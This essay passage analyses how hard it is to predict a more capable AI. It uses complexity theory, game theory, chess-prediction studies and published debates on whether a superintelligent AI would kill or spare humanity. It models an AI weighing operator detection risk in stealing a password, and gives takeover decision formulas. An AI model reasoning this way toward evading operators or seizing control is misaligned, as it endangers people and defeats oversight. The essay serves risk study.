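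Changing the language could lengthen one plan's description by up to c bits and shorten the other's by up to c bits, so we can be sure that two plans keep the same order only if the gap between them is more than 2c. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the inventors of this measure, who supposed that reasonable choices of language would give results that differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". Even if c were only 100 bits, 2c would be 200, and the theorem would not guarantee that the password stays simpler than the company.

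*LT^2C^2* (2013) calls it "a fundamental problem" that the complexity of short sequences depends on the choice of machine. For any given sequence, some machine makes it as simple as possible. Somebody could make the front company the simplest plan by using a language with a one-letter command for founding it.

Scientists can tolerate a large constant because they keep collecting evidence. *The Relativity of Induction* explains that two people who start with different languages will give the same hypotheses different initial probabilities, but that finitely many observations will override the difference. A forecaster who has to predict one plan, once, has no such observations to correct her.

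Even if we knew that an AI used Occam's razor itself, we would also need to know the language in which it measures simplicity before we could predict what it would do. AIXI, for example, is a theoretical agent that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses about its environment and acts to maximize its expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that nobody has found an invariance theorem for AIXI, and describe choices of language that would make it "misbehave drastically".

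We also can't work out what an AI wants from its behaviour and Occam's razor alone. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey includes a proof that these are not enough to separate an agent's preferences from its method of planning. Suppose a system steals a password and sets off an alarm. It may have wanted computing power and planned badly, or wanted to set off the alarm and planned well. We need further assumptions to decide between these explanations.

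### Costs in the AI's own units

In the model of the thousand plans, each plan had a single cost. To use the model, a forecaster has to supply each plan's cost to the AI.

Suppose that stealing the password takes the AI one hour of computing and carries a 20% chance of detection, while founding the company takes 500 hours and carries a 2% chance. If the operators catch the AI, they will take away access that is worth 10,000 hours to it. The expected costs are:

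- password: 1 + 0.20 × 10,000 = 2,001 hours
- company: 500 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 700 hours

The password plan takes one five-hundredth of the work, but its total in hours is nearly three times as high once the risk of detection is included. If the AI would lose less than about 2,770 hours by being detected, the password plan would have the lower total. To know which plan has the lower total, the forecaster therefore has to know how much the AI stands to lose, and she can't learn that by comparing the work in the two plans.

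The AI's choice of plan also depends on its deadline. An AI that expected its operators to replace it within a week would have no use for a plan that takes a month, and might accept a high risk of detection because it had little to lose. A copy of the same program with a year to spare could reasonably choose a slower plan with a lower risk of detection.

An elaborate plan may also be worth its price because it is more reliable. The model counted every plan as either working or not working, but most real plans only have some chance of working. Suppose that the AI's goal is worth 100 units to it, that plan A costs 1 unit and works 90% of the time, and that plan B costs 2 units and works 80% of the time. If the plans fail independently, using both will fail only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time. The expected gains are:

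- A alone: 0.90 × 100 − 1 = 89
- B alone: 0.80 × 100 − 2 = 78
- A and B together: 0.98 × 100 − 3 = 95

B adds 8 units of expected value for 2 units of cost, though an observer who knew that A cost little and usually worked might call B a waste. If the AI could wait and use B only when A had failed, its expected gain would rise to 96.8. But it might not be able to wait, because a failed theft could lead the operators to close the other route too.

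In this example the AI spends 3 units, although the forecaster can name a plan that costs 1. The earlier ceiling applied only to plans that deliver the same result with the same reliability. A looser ceiling still holds. An AI that could gain 89 units with plan A will not choose anything with a lower expected gain, and no plan can bring in more than 100, so it will never choose a plan that costs more than 11. In general, if our best plan costs c and works with probability p, and the goal is worth V, then the AI will spend no more than

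c + (1 − p)V.

The most that a plan could cost and still be worth choosing over ours is the cost of our plan plus the value the AI should expect to lose from the chance that our plan fails. When our plan is nearly certain to work, this limit is tight, and we can rule out many plans because they cost too much. When our plan is unreliable and the AI has a lot to gain, a very expensive plan may be reasonable.

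### The smuggler and the inspector

The costs considered so far have not depended on the forecast, but they may if the AI's opponents act on their predictions and the AI knows this.

Consider a smuggler who has two routes across a border. The cheap route costs him 1 and the dear route costs him 3. An inspector can watch only one of them. If he takes the route that she isn't watching, he gets a prize worth 10, and she loses 10. If he takes the route that she is watching, he gets nothing but still pays for the journey. His payoffs are:

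| | She watches the cheap route | She watches the dear route |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the cheap route | −1 | 9 |
| He takes the dear route | 7 | −3 |

An inspector who expected the smuggler to take the simplest route would always watch the cheap one. The smuggler would soon notice, take the expensive route every time and make 7 per trip. If the inspector realized this and moved to the expensive route, the smuggler would go back to the cheap one and make 9. Whichever route either of them settles on, one of them has a reason to change.

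The only stable arrangement is for both to choose at random with the right probabilities. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Let q be the probability that the inspector watches the cheap route. The smuggler will mix his routes only if they pay him equally well:

10(1 − q) − 1 = 10q − 3, which gives q = 0.6.

Let p be the probability that the smuggler takes the cheap route. The inspector expects to lose 10(1 − p) if she watches the cheap route and 10p if she watches the expensive one. She will randomize between the routes only if these losses are equal, so p = 0.5. In equilibrium, she watches the cheap route 60% of the time, and he takes the expensive route half the time even though it costs three times as much.

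In this game, the inspector knows everything on the forecaster's list (what the smuggler wants, both of his plans and what each plan costs him), but she still can't predict his next trip any better than by tossing a coin.

The smuggler also uses each route half the time regardless of what the routes cost, which may seem odd. If a new toll raised the cost of the expensive route from 3 to 5, the inspector would watch the cheap route 70% of the time, and the smuggler would still use the expensive route half the time. The toll makes the expensive route less attractive, but the inspector now watches it less often, and the lower risk of being caught offsets the toll.

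Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, found the same pattern in law enforcement. He called the mistake of treating a rational opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Going out without an umbrella doesn't affect the chance of rain, but if fewer drivers speed, the police have less reason to patrol. In Tsebelis's model, a higher fine for speeding reduces speeding at first. The police then patrol less, drivers notice, and speeding returns to its old level, while enforcement stays less frequent than before.

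One might object that real drivers and police officers don't calculate equilibria. Tsebelis replied that they don't need to, because the same equilibrium can arise if both sides simply keep switching to whatever has been paying better. His conclusion does need a game in which no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the dear route cost more than 10, no rational smuggler would ever use it, and raising its cost that far would certainly change his behaviour. The smuggler must also be able to respond to the inspector's habits. An AI that had no idea that anyone was trying to predict it would have no reason to avoid the cheap route on that account. (Models that can recognise tests have at least some of the information they would need.)

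### What Foster and Young proved

The inspector needed to know the smuggler's exact costs to find her 60%. Foster and Young studied players who lack this knowledge.

Foster and Young use the game of matching pennies as their example. Two players, A and B, each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. When the prize is always a dollar, and a dollar is worth the same to each player however the game goes, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Neither can predict the other's next move, but both know the probabilities, and Foster and Young count this as good prediction.

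Now suppose the prizes are snacks. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If A plays heads and B plays tails, A buys B a Coke, and if the other way round, a bag of chips. The players play once a day and don't know how much the other likes each snack.

B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is next. If A expects tails, A will play tails to match. But if B is good at predicting A, B will expect this and play heads, so A's prediction will be wrong. The two players can't both predict well if both are sure what to play. At least one has to choose at random, and the other has to know the probabilities.

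A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127. Then B will randomise only if

0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake),

where u is the value of each outcome to B. If B's tastes could be any real numbers within some range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. B's record of past games can lead her to only finitely many different predictions on a given day, so the probability that any of them makes her indifferent is also zero. It follows that on any given day at least one player is predicting badly.

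This argument is for players who care only about today's snack. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead, though the proof is much harder. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to use all of their options some of the time. Before play begins, a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, changes each payoff, and each player sees only her own payoffs. The players then repeat the game forever and learn about each other only by watching each other play. If the random changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other.

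Foster and Young say that a player learns to predict if the average of |p_t − q_t|² over all rounds so far tends to zero, where p_t is her forecast of her opponent's probabilities in round t and q_t is the actual probabilities. This definition is quite generous, because she can make any number of bad forecasts as long as they become rare. In an early version of the paper, they claimed that somebody would be badly wrong "in almost every time period", but in the published abstract they claim that this happens "a positive fraction of the time".

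The theorem does not cover every contest between an AI and its operators. If one route is best for the AI whatever the operators do, they can easily predict it. The theorem is also about the players' own predictions, and Foster and Young note that an observer may still see regular patterns. For example, suppose each player assumes that the other's next move will follow the average of the other's past moves, and plays the best response to that. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies then approach the equilibrium. An observer could forecast how often each side will play heads, even though the players still predict each other's next strategy badly.

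Under different assumptions, rational players can learn to predict each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that they do so in repeated games if each begins by giving some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. This condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on what she believes about the other's. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) constructed a very large class of strategies that meets it. The class includes every strategy a computer could carry out, along with the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. To construct it, they used a *reflective oracle*, a theoretical device that programs can consult about the behaviour of other programs, including ones that consult the same device.

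Wyeth and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Their class is countable, so it cannot cover payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two options exactly equal in value, which lets a rational player randomise. An ordinary computer can approximate the oracle as closely as one likes, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close the approximation is. The players also all have access to the same oracle, so the result gives a forecaster little reason for confidence if she is much weaker than the system she is trying to predict. In matching pennies with equal prizes, if the players care little about the future, each eventually learns that the other will play heads about half the time.

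## Does the low cost of sparing humans predict that an AI would spare them?

The smuggler and the inspector were well matched, and each could cause the other significant losses. A far more capable AI might lose almost nothing by leaving humanity alone, and many people conclude that it would do so. This argument is common among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

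Imagine an AI that has spread into space and wants as much energy as it can get. The Sun shines in every direction, and Earth catches very little of the light. If r is Earth's radius (about 6.4 million metres) and d is its distance from the Sun (about 150 billion metres), Earth's share is

πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The AI could take all the rest and leave our days as bright as they are now.

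Keeping only the people alive would take far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing the food takes more. People spend larger fractions of their wealth on things they hardly care about, so it seems odd to expect an AI that could dismantle planets to refuse us so little.

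Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts the fraction and applies it to the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion:

4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ × $170,000,000,000 = $77.18.

Arnault will not send you $77.18 merely because he can easily afford it. His $170 billion would buy fewer than three billion things at $77 each, and there are many more things than that to buy. If he did spend $77 on a cookie, his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

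In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with smaller examples. You could easily keep forty-one stones in your house and give the nearest anthill all the sugar it needs, but you probably do neither. An AI would use 800 gigawatts on us only if it preferred the result to everything else it could do with that power. If it did, it would hardly need the rest of the solar system to supply the power, since 800 gigawatts is a small part of the sunlight that already falls on Earth.

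This reply assumes that the AI has a use for all the energy it can reach. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that went off to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a helper that isn't lazy. Commercial pressure favours systems that work hard at their assigned tasks, but a system that works hard to make money by next year need not care how much energy it will control in a million years. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith regards this as a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which he notes often assume a concern for the whole future that ordinary commercial tasks would not obviously produce (Carlsmith 2024, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*).

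### What the price leaves out

Sparing humans would take more than giving up the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. The AI would probably collect its energy with a *Dyson swarm*, a vast cloud of solar panels orbiting the Sun. Panels closer to the Sun would orbit faster than Earth, so it would be hard to keep a gap in the swarm lined up with us. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI would have to aim the panels' waste heat carefully to avoid cooking us.

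The AI would also start out on Earth, with no swarm. It could use the oceans to cool its computers and the rock to build probes. Holding back would delay its expansion, and distant galaxies would move permanently out of reach in the meantime. In a comment on Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay a rapidly growing AI economy by about a month, which would make hardly any difference to the resources it eventually reached. He thought pollution from rapid industrial growth was a more plausible danger to us than the loss of the Sun.

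Soares's essay describes a more serious drawback to sparing humans. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if humanity by itself did not. To spare us, the AI would then have to give up some sunlight and either accept the risk of a rival or use resources to prevent one. Soares thought that taking humans apart would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt.

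A commenter replied that monitoring would take little energy too, since the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person for a modest multiple of the power that person's body uses. If the guards needed 10,000 watts per person, monitoring all 8 billion people would take 80 trillion watts, or about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output.

But the AI has to deal with us before it controls the Sun's output. If all it has is a one-gigawatt data centre, its whole power supply comes to an eighth of a watt per person. Soares's argument is strongest at this early stage, when guarding us would take a large share of the AI's resources and a rival would be most dangerous. The sunlight argument applies to an AI that already has vast amounts of energy. An AI could therefore kill us early on, even if keeping us alive later would have taken a tiny fraction of its energy.

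### How little concern would be enough

Christiano agreed that the AI would need some motive to spare humans, but he thought a tiny one would be enough. He estimated that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more than that to preserve the environment, avoid killing strangers or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Since nobody has a model of AI psychology that reliably predicts no concern for the civilisation that built the AI, he did not see how Soares could be confident of the outcome.

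Let c be the fraction of its resources that the AI would give up by sparing us, and w the largest fraction it would be willing to give up. It spares us if w > c. If w is zero, it won't spare us however small c is. If w is one part in a billion, the AI will give up one part in 2.2 billion but not one part in 100 million. A small c therefore means the AI needs to care about us only slightly, but a forecaster would have to know w to nine or ten decimal places, and nobody knows any AI's motives that precisely.

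Slight concern for humans could also mean either that an AI would give up a fixed share of its resources for them or that it would give up a fixed amount of whatever it wants. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and would give up 1,000 of them to keep humanity alive. Earth gets one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If the AI can make a trillion paperclips from all that sunlight, Earth's share is worth about 454 paperclips, and it spares us. If it then learns to make ten trillion from the same light, Earth's share is worth about 4,540, and it doesn't spare us. The AI cares about us as much as before, and Earth's share of the light hasn't changed, but the AI can now make more paperclips from it.

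Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, proves a general version of this. He gives an AI's concern for humans a weight α between 0 and 1, with the remaining weight on its own goal. Let x be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI, b the value of that standard of living, and κ what the AI could produce with all the resources. For an AI that no longer needs anything from humans, they can be that well off only if

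α ≥ κx / (κx + b).

As κx grows, the required weight approaches 1, so the AI would have to care about almost nothing except humans. But if x shrinks as fast as κ grows, because technology lets people live well on less, κx and the required weight stay the same. Mohseni accepts that his claim about nearly perfect concern depends on *insatiable goals*, whose demand for resources grows faster than any such savings. An AI that had nearly all it wanted would be much closer to the one Christiano describes.

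An AI might also have a slight preference against sparing humans, because it dislikes us a little or wants this particular planet for a data centre. Christiano's comment mentions both AIs that want humans to survive and AIs that want them to die, and either preference is easy to act on if doing so takes few resources. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, but he pointed out that people who preserve a wilderness often alter it to suit themselves. Similarly, an AI that liked having people around might prefer to replace us with an improved version.

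Some of this disagreement is about what Soares was claiming. He meant to show only that an AI with no concern for us would kill us, and he argued in other essays that we should expect no concern. Christiano gave around a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thought war between AIs, or a weak AI's struggle to win control, was more likely to cause those deaths than an indifferent AI taking resources. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about 20%. He described the original figures as extremely rough.

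### Trade and comparative advantage

An AI that cared nothing for us might still keep us alive if we had something to sell. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. This is the principle of *comparative advantage*, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

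| | Hours for 10 hotdogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Trading saves Freedonia an hour, even though it makes both goods faster than Sylvania does.

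The arithmetic assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land and save two hours by farming it, Freedonia would gain more from conquest than from trade. Similarly, trade would be better for an AI only if humans could make something more valuable with their sunlight, food and land than the AI could. Yudkowsky compares humans to horses, which could still pull carts after the car arrived, but whose work was not always worth the cost of their hay. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner.

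Comparative advantage can still raise wages while the AI's own labour is scarce. The economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument Mohseni discusses, holds that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI was better at all of them, because the supply of AI would be limited. But Smith recognises that if energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to run more AI might be profitable.

In Mohseni's model, θ is the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without human help. An AI with no concern for humans will give up at most a share 1 − θ of the resources, since that is all human help is worth to it. If people needed 10% of the resources to live as well as before, an AI that could produce 70% of its output alone could give up enough, because its limit would be 30%. An AI that could produce 95% alone would give up at most 5%, and at θ = 1 it would give up nothing. Even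 when a good bargain is possible, people may not get it, because an AI with enough bargaining power has to offer them only slightly more than they would have if the talks failed.

Soares conceded that an AI might preserve records of our brains and sell them to aliens, though he didn't think people usually mean this when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave us alone.

### The cost of a fight

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, began a comment on Carlsmith's essay with the premise that taking over the world by violence has a cost. If that cost is high enough, an AI has a reason to compromise with us even if it has no affection for us and doesn't need our labour. His *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that those with goals unlike ours can pursue them openly and bargain with us, which would give them less reason to deceive us.

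Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, support a similar proposal with a game. Humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other, which means trying to disempower them for good, or to ignore them:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking pays better whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think that current law creates this situation, because a company owns its AI and has every reason to shut it down if its goals turn out wrong. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that peace brought a long series of profitable exchanges. On the payoffs in the table, if future trade is worth more than 2,000 to each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.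 (Attacking an attacker still pays, so each side must also expect the other to hold off.)

Salib and Goldstein limit the argument to AIs with abilities roughly like ours. They accept that much stronger AIs might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them, though they think comparative advantage could delay that for a long time. So their proposal may help during the early period, when Soares's point about rivals is most pressing, but it gives much less reason to expect that an AI able to build a Dyson swarm would spare us.

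Wars also happen when both sides would have preferred a settlement. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein discusses two reasons. The sides may misjudge each other's strength, and they may be unable to trust each other's promises. He expects both problems to be unusually severe between humans and AIs, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. An AI growing stronger every month might sincerely offer good terms today but have no reason to honour them next year. Knowing this, people might try to stop the AI while they still could.

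### Carlsmith's comparison

Carlsmith's framework weighs what an AI would lose by sparing humans against what it would risk by fighting them. In a later essay, Carlsmith considers an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and has an even chance of getting away with $10 million. Whether she tries it depends on how much she wants the money if she must live on the run to keep it, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad getting caught would be, and how happy she is in her job.

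For an AI, let p be the chance that its best takeover plan succeeds, S the value it places on success, I its dislike of the steps involved, F the value of failure, and N the value of its best peaceful alternative. In simplified form, takeover is worth attempting if

p(S − I) + (1 − p)F > N.

Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed one at 0, and its peaceful alternative at 60, and has no objection to any of the steps in the attack. It should attack if its chance of success is above 60%. If failure would be so bad that the AI values it at −100, the chance must be above 80%.

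Suppose that the AI doesn't care about us at all and values resources in proportion to their quantity, and that people would peacefully let it have everything in the solar system except Earth's sunlight. N is then smaller than S by only one part in 2.2 billion. If a failed attack would leave the AI with nothing, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below one in 2.2 billion. This is the most favourable case for Barnett's view.

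The result changes if sparing humans is also risky for the AI. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that we would build a rival that took everything if left alone, the AI should attack whenever its chance of failure was below about one in a million. The prediction then depends on which of two very small probabilities is larger, and we have no reliable way to estimate either for a system much more capable than we are.

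Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk avoids most of these difficulties by assuming that takeover would be very easy and many methods would work. If the probability of success, p, is close to 1, the AI hardly needs to consider failure. If it has many routes, it can probably find one that it doesn't mind taking. It will then attack even if it only slightly prefers success to the peaceful alternative. Carlsmith thinks an AI might plausibly reach such a position, but we may well be able to prevent it. When takeover is hard, all five quantities matter, and developers can try to change them by making failure more likely or giving the AI a more attractive alternative.

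An AI that takes over must also decide what to do with people once it has won and they can no longer threaten it. Their fate then has no effect on its chance of success, so the decision depends on what they can offer it and on how w compares with c.

### Which estimates hold up

When Soares judges that killing us would be easier than monitoring us, he is comparing methods he can describe. People who expect an AI to avoid war because war uses so many resources are also thinking of wars they can describe. As with the thousand plans, the option that takes the fewest resources is probably one nobody has thought of. The AI might know a way to make humans harmless that takes fewer resources than guarding them, or a way to kill everyone at no risk to itself. We can't tell whether our estimate for sparing humans or our estimate for killing them is further off.

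A spacefaring AI would need no more than Earth's sunlight and a little engineering to keep us alive, so we can reject a forecast that it would kill us because it lacked the resources to spare us. But this limit is measured in energy, and we don't know what else the AI could do with that energy or how much it would want to do it.

Yudkowsky's reply about Arnault doesn't depend on a list of plans either. An AI that gains nothing from our survival and loses even slightly by it does better without us. The same reasoning supports Christiano, because an AI will keep us alive if it values our survival more than the least it would have to give up to do so. To choose between these forecasts, we would need evidence about what a particular AI values and how early it would have to decide.

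## What chess and Go show about predicting a stronger player

Chess databases record every move and both players' ratings for hundreds of millions of games, so researchers can measure how often a model of weak players predicts a stronger player's move. By contrast, nobody can yet test a forecast about an AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar panels.

A chess rating rises when a player wins and falls when she loses. A player rated 200 points above her opponent wins about 75% of the time. On Lichess, a free chess site, the average rating is 1525, and one player in ten is rated above 2000.

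### The Maia experiments

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one narrow rating band, and the bands range from 1100 to 1900. An ordinary chess engine looks for the best move, while a Maia network predicts the move that players in its band are most likely to make. Maia doesn't calculate ahead, because doing so made its predictions worse. The tests used new games and left out each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart.

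The network trained on 1900-rated players correctly named 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players. That is a model of strong players predicting weak ones. Results in the other direction come from Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, who tested three of the original networks, several engines and a new network on the same positions. Here are the percentages of moves that each one named correctly:

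| Predictor | Players under 1600 | Players 1600–1999 | Players 2000 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.48 | 49.13 | 45.85 |
| Maia 1500 | 50.79 | 52.61 | 50.76 |
| Maia 1900 | 48.51 | 52.26 | 53.20 |
| Maia-2 | 51.72 | 54.15 | 53.87 |
| Leela 1500 | 40.46 | 44.45 | 48.69 |
| Leela 2200 | 39.79 | 43.97 | 47.11 |
| Leela 3200 | 39.97 | 44.29 | 47.75 |
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.22 | 38.25 | 40.71 |
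| Stockfish, depth 9 | 36.00 | 38.78 | 43.26 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.86 | 39.83 | 44.61 |

Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings into account. Leela and Stockfish are engines built to win. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's ratings are on their own scale.

The network trained only on 1100-rated play correctly predicted 45.85% of the moves of players rated above 2000, and the 1900 network got about seven percentage points more. Neither could have come near 100%, because even the same person doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. Maia-2, the best predictor in the table, got 53.87% right, so the 1100 network correctly predicted about 85% as many moves as Maia-2 did.

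Predicting stronger players was harder than predicting weaker ones, as Vinge's principle would lead us to expect. The 1100 network did seven points worse than the 1900 network at predicting the strongest players, while the 1900 network did only three points worse than the 1100 network at predicting the weakest. This comparison is rough, because the strongest players were further in rating from the 1100 network than the weakest were from the 1900 network.

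Predicting a series of moves is much harder than predicting one. The 1100 network has a 45.85% chance of predicting a given move correctly. If its predictions were independent, it would get ten in a row about once in 2,400 attempts, and on the same assumption Maia-2 would do so about once in 490. Real moves aren't independent, since one forced move often follows another. Both networks also receive the actual position before each prediction, whereas someone writing down all ten moves in advance would have to guess the opponent's replies too.

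A single 1100-rated player would probably do worse than the network. The network picks the move that is most common among many players, which leaves out most of the odd mistakes that individuals make. This may be why most of the Maia networks did best on players rated slightly above those they had learned from.

### Why good moves are easier to predict

Tang and colleagues found that every model was generally worse at predicting bad moves than good ones. They explain this by saying that people try to avoid mistakes, and that the mistakes they do make are more random. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found the same pattern. They also found that prediction was easier when the best move was much better than the second best, often because the best move was an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece.

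This seems to count against Vinge's principle. Stronger players make better moves, so shouldn't they be easier to predict?

Whether stronger players are easier to predict depends on the predictor. In the table, the 1900 network's accuracy rises from 48.51% to 53.20% as the players get stronger, while the 1100 network's falls from 51.48% to 45.85%. Good moves include recaptures that any beginner would see and quiet moves that only a master would find. Both networks can predict the recaptures, but the 1100 network learned from players who usually miss the quiet moves.

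The finding is compatible with Vinge's principle, which is only that a weaker player can't predict *all* of a stronger player's moves. But it is evidence against treating every move of a stronger player as equally likely, as the woman facing Deep Blue did.

Playing chess well isn't enough to predict other players' moves well. Stockfish at depth 15 correctly predicted only 37% of the moves of players rated under 1600, while the network that imitates 1100-rated players predicted 51%.

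### From people to engines

All the players in these tests were human. The 900-point gap between ratings of 1100 and 2000 is large at a chess club, but some players on Lichess are 2,600 rating points apart, and the best engines are stronger than any of them. Even against an early version of Leela, a grandmaster scored only 4 of 44 possible game points, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*.

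McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also counted how often different programs chose the same move in the same position, which gives some idea of how well a model of human players would predict an engine. Maia's 1100 network matched Stockfish at depth 15 in 42% of positions, and its 1900 network did so in 46%. The match with a very strong version of Leela ranged from 57% to 63%. Learning from much better human players improved the match by only four to six percentage points.

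More surprisingly, Leela and Stockfish agreed only 47% of the time. Leela plays far better than a 1900-rated person, yet it was hardly any better than the 1900 network at predicting Stockfish's move. So a capability gap doesn't explain every failed prediction. Much of the difficulty probably comes from positions with several good moves, where even an equally strong player would have to guess.

These figures may still overstate how well the human models predict a stronger player. The positions came from games between people, so no engine had steered the game towards positions that people find confusing. Maia also uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, which could make their moves more alike.

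### Moves that experts did not expect

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). The usual estimate of the chance that a human would have played it, one in 10,000, came from AlphaGo's own model of human play.

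That figure is about human players. Someone forecasting AlphaGo should have given the move a better chance, because the program had also learned from games against itself. The commentators knew this, but the move still surprised them. Move 37 is famous because it was surprising, so we can't use it to estimate how many of AlphaGo's other moves a professional would have predicted.

Endgame tablebases provide stranger examples. A *tablebase* records perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. To make one, a computer starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards one move at a time, until it has found the result of each position and how many moves any win takes. In one position with a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights, the stronger side needs 262 moves to force checkmate.

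Experts could check that these moves win, but they couldn't explain them. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster would play such endings no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before. The board has only six pieces, the rules are those of ordinary chess, and the goal can be described in a few words. Yet a person watching most of the 262 moves would see no progress.

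Other superhuman play is easier to understand. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered many human chess concepts from the program's internal calculations, although it had never seen a human game. Apparently, some of the same ideas are useful to good players of any kind. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level and found that its deeper layers matched human concepts less closely. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play.

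Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn ideas from AlphaZero that are new to them. They searched its internal calculations for concepts that were absent from human play but still teachable. Four grandmasters each tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on new positions.

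With only four players, practice could account for some of the gain. But the result suggests that some of AlphaZero's best ideas are like the four-move checkmate, which a player can check but not find, rather than the air conditioner, which nobody in the tenth century would have understood. It doesn't show how many, because Schut and colleagues deliberately kept the teachable ones. The grandmasters also had AlphaZero's solutions to study. A forecaster trying to predict an uncooperative AI's plans would have no such examples until the AI had carried out some of those plans.

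### Would a winning plan look stupid or elegant?

Even if we can't name a stronger player's plan, we may be able to predict what kind of plan it will be. King (2023) argued in *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the plan by which an AI defeated humanity would probably look idiotic. The early chess engines that beat people valued the pieces much as people had in the 18th century, found no new openings and played ugly moves. King also reasoned that if a plan looked sensible, some group of people would already be trying it. In his example, someone answers a phone call offering free mayonnaise and ends up joining a cult and breaking into a military armoury in Mexico.

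King added that a great many plans look stupid to us, so the AI's plan is likely to be one of them. Like the argument about the thousand plans and the shuffled costs, this assumes that a plan that looks stupid is about as likely to work as one that looks sensible. That assumption is doubtful, because most plans that look stupid are stupid. And even if nobody tries a sensible-looking plan, it might still work for an AI, which might have speed or knowledge that people lack.

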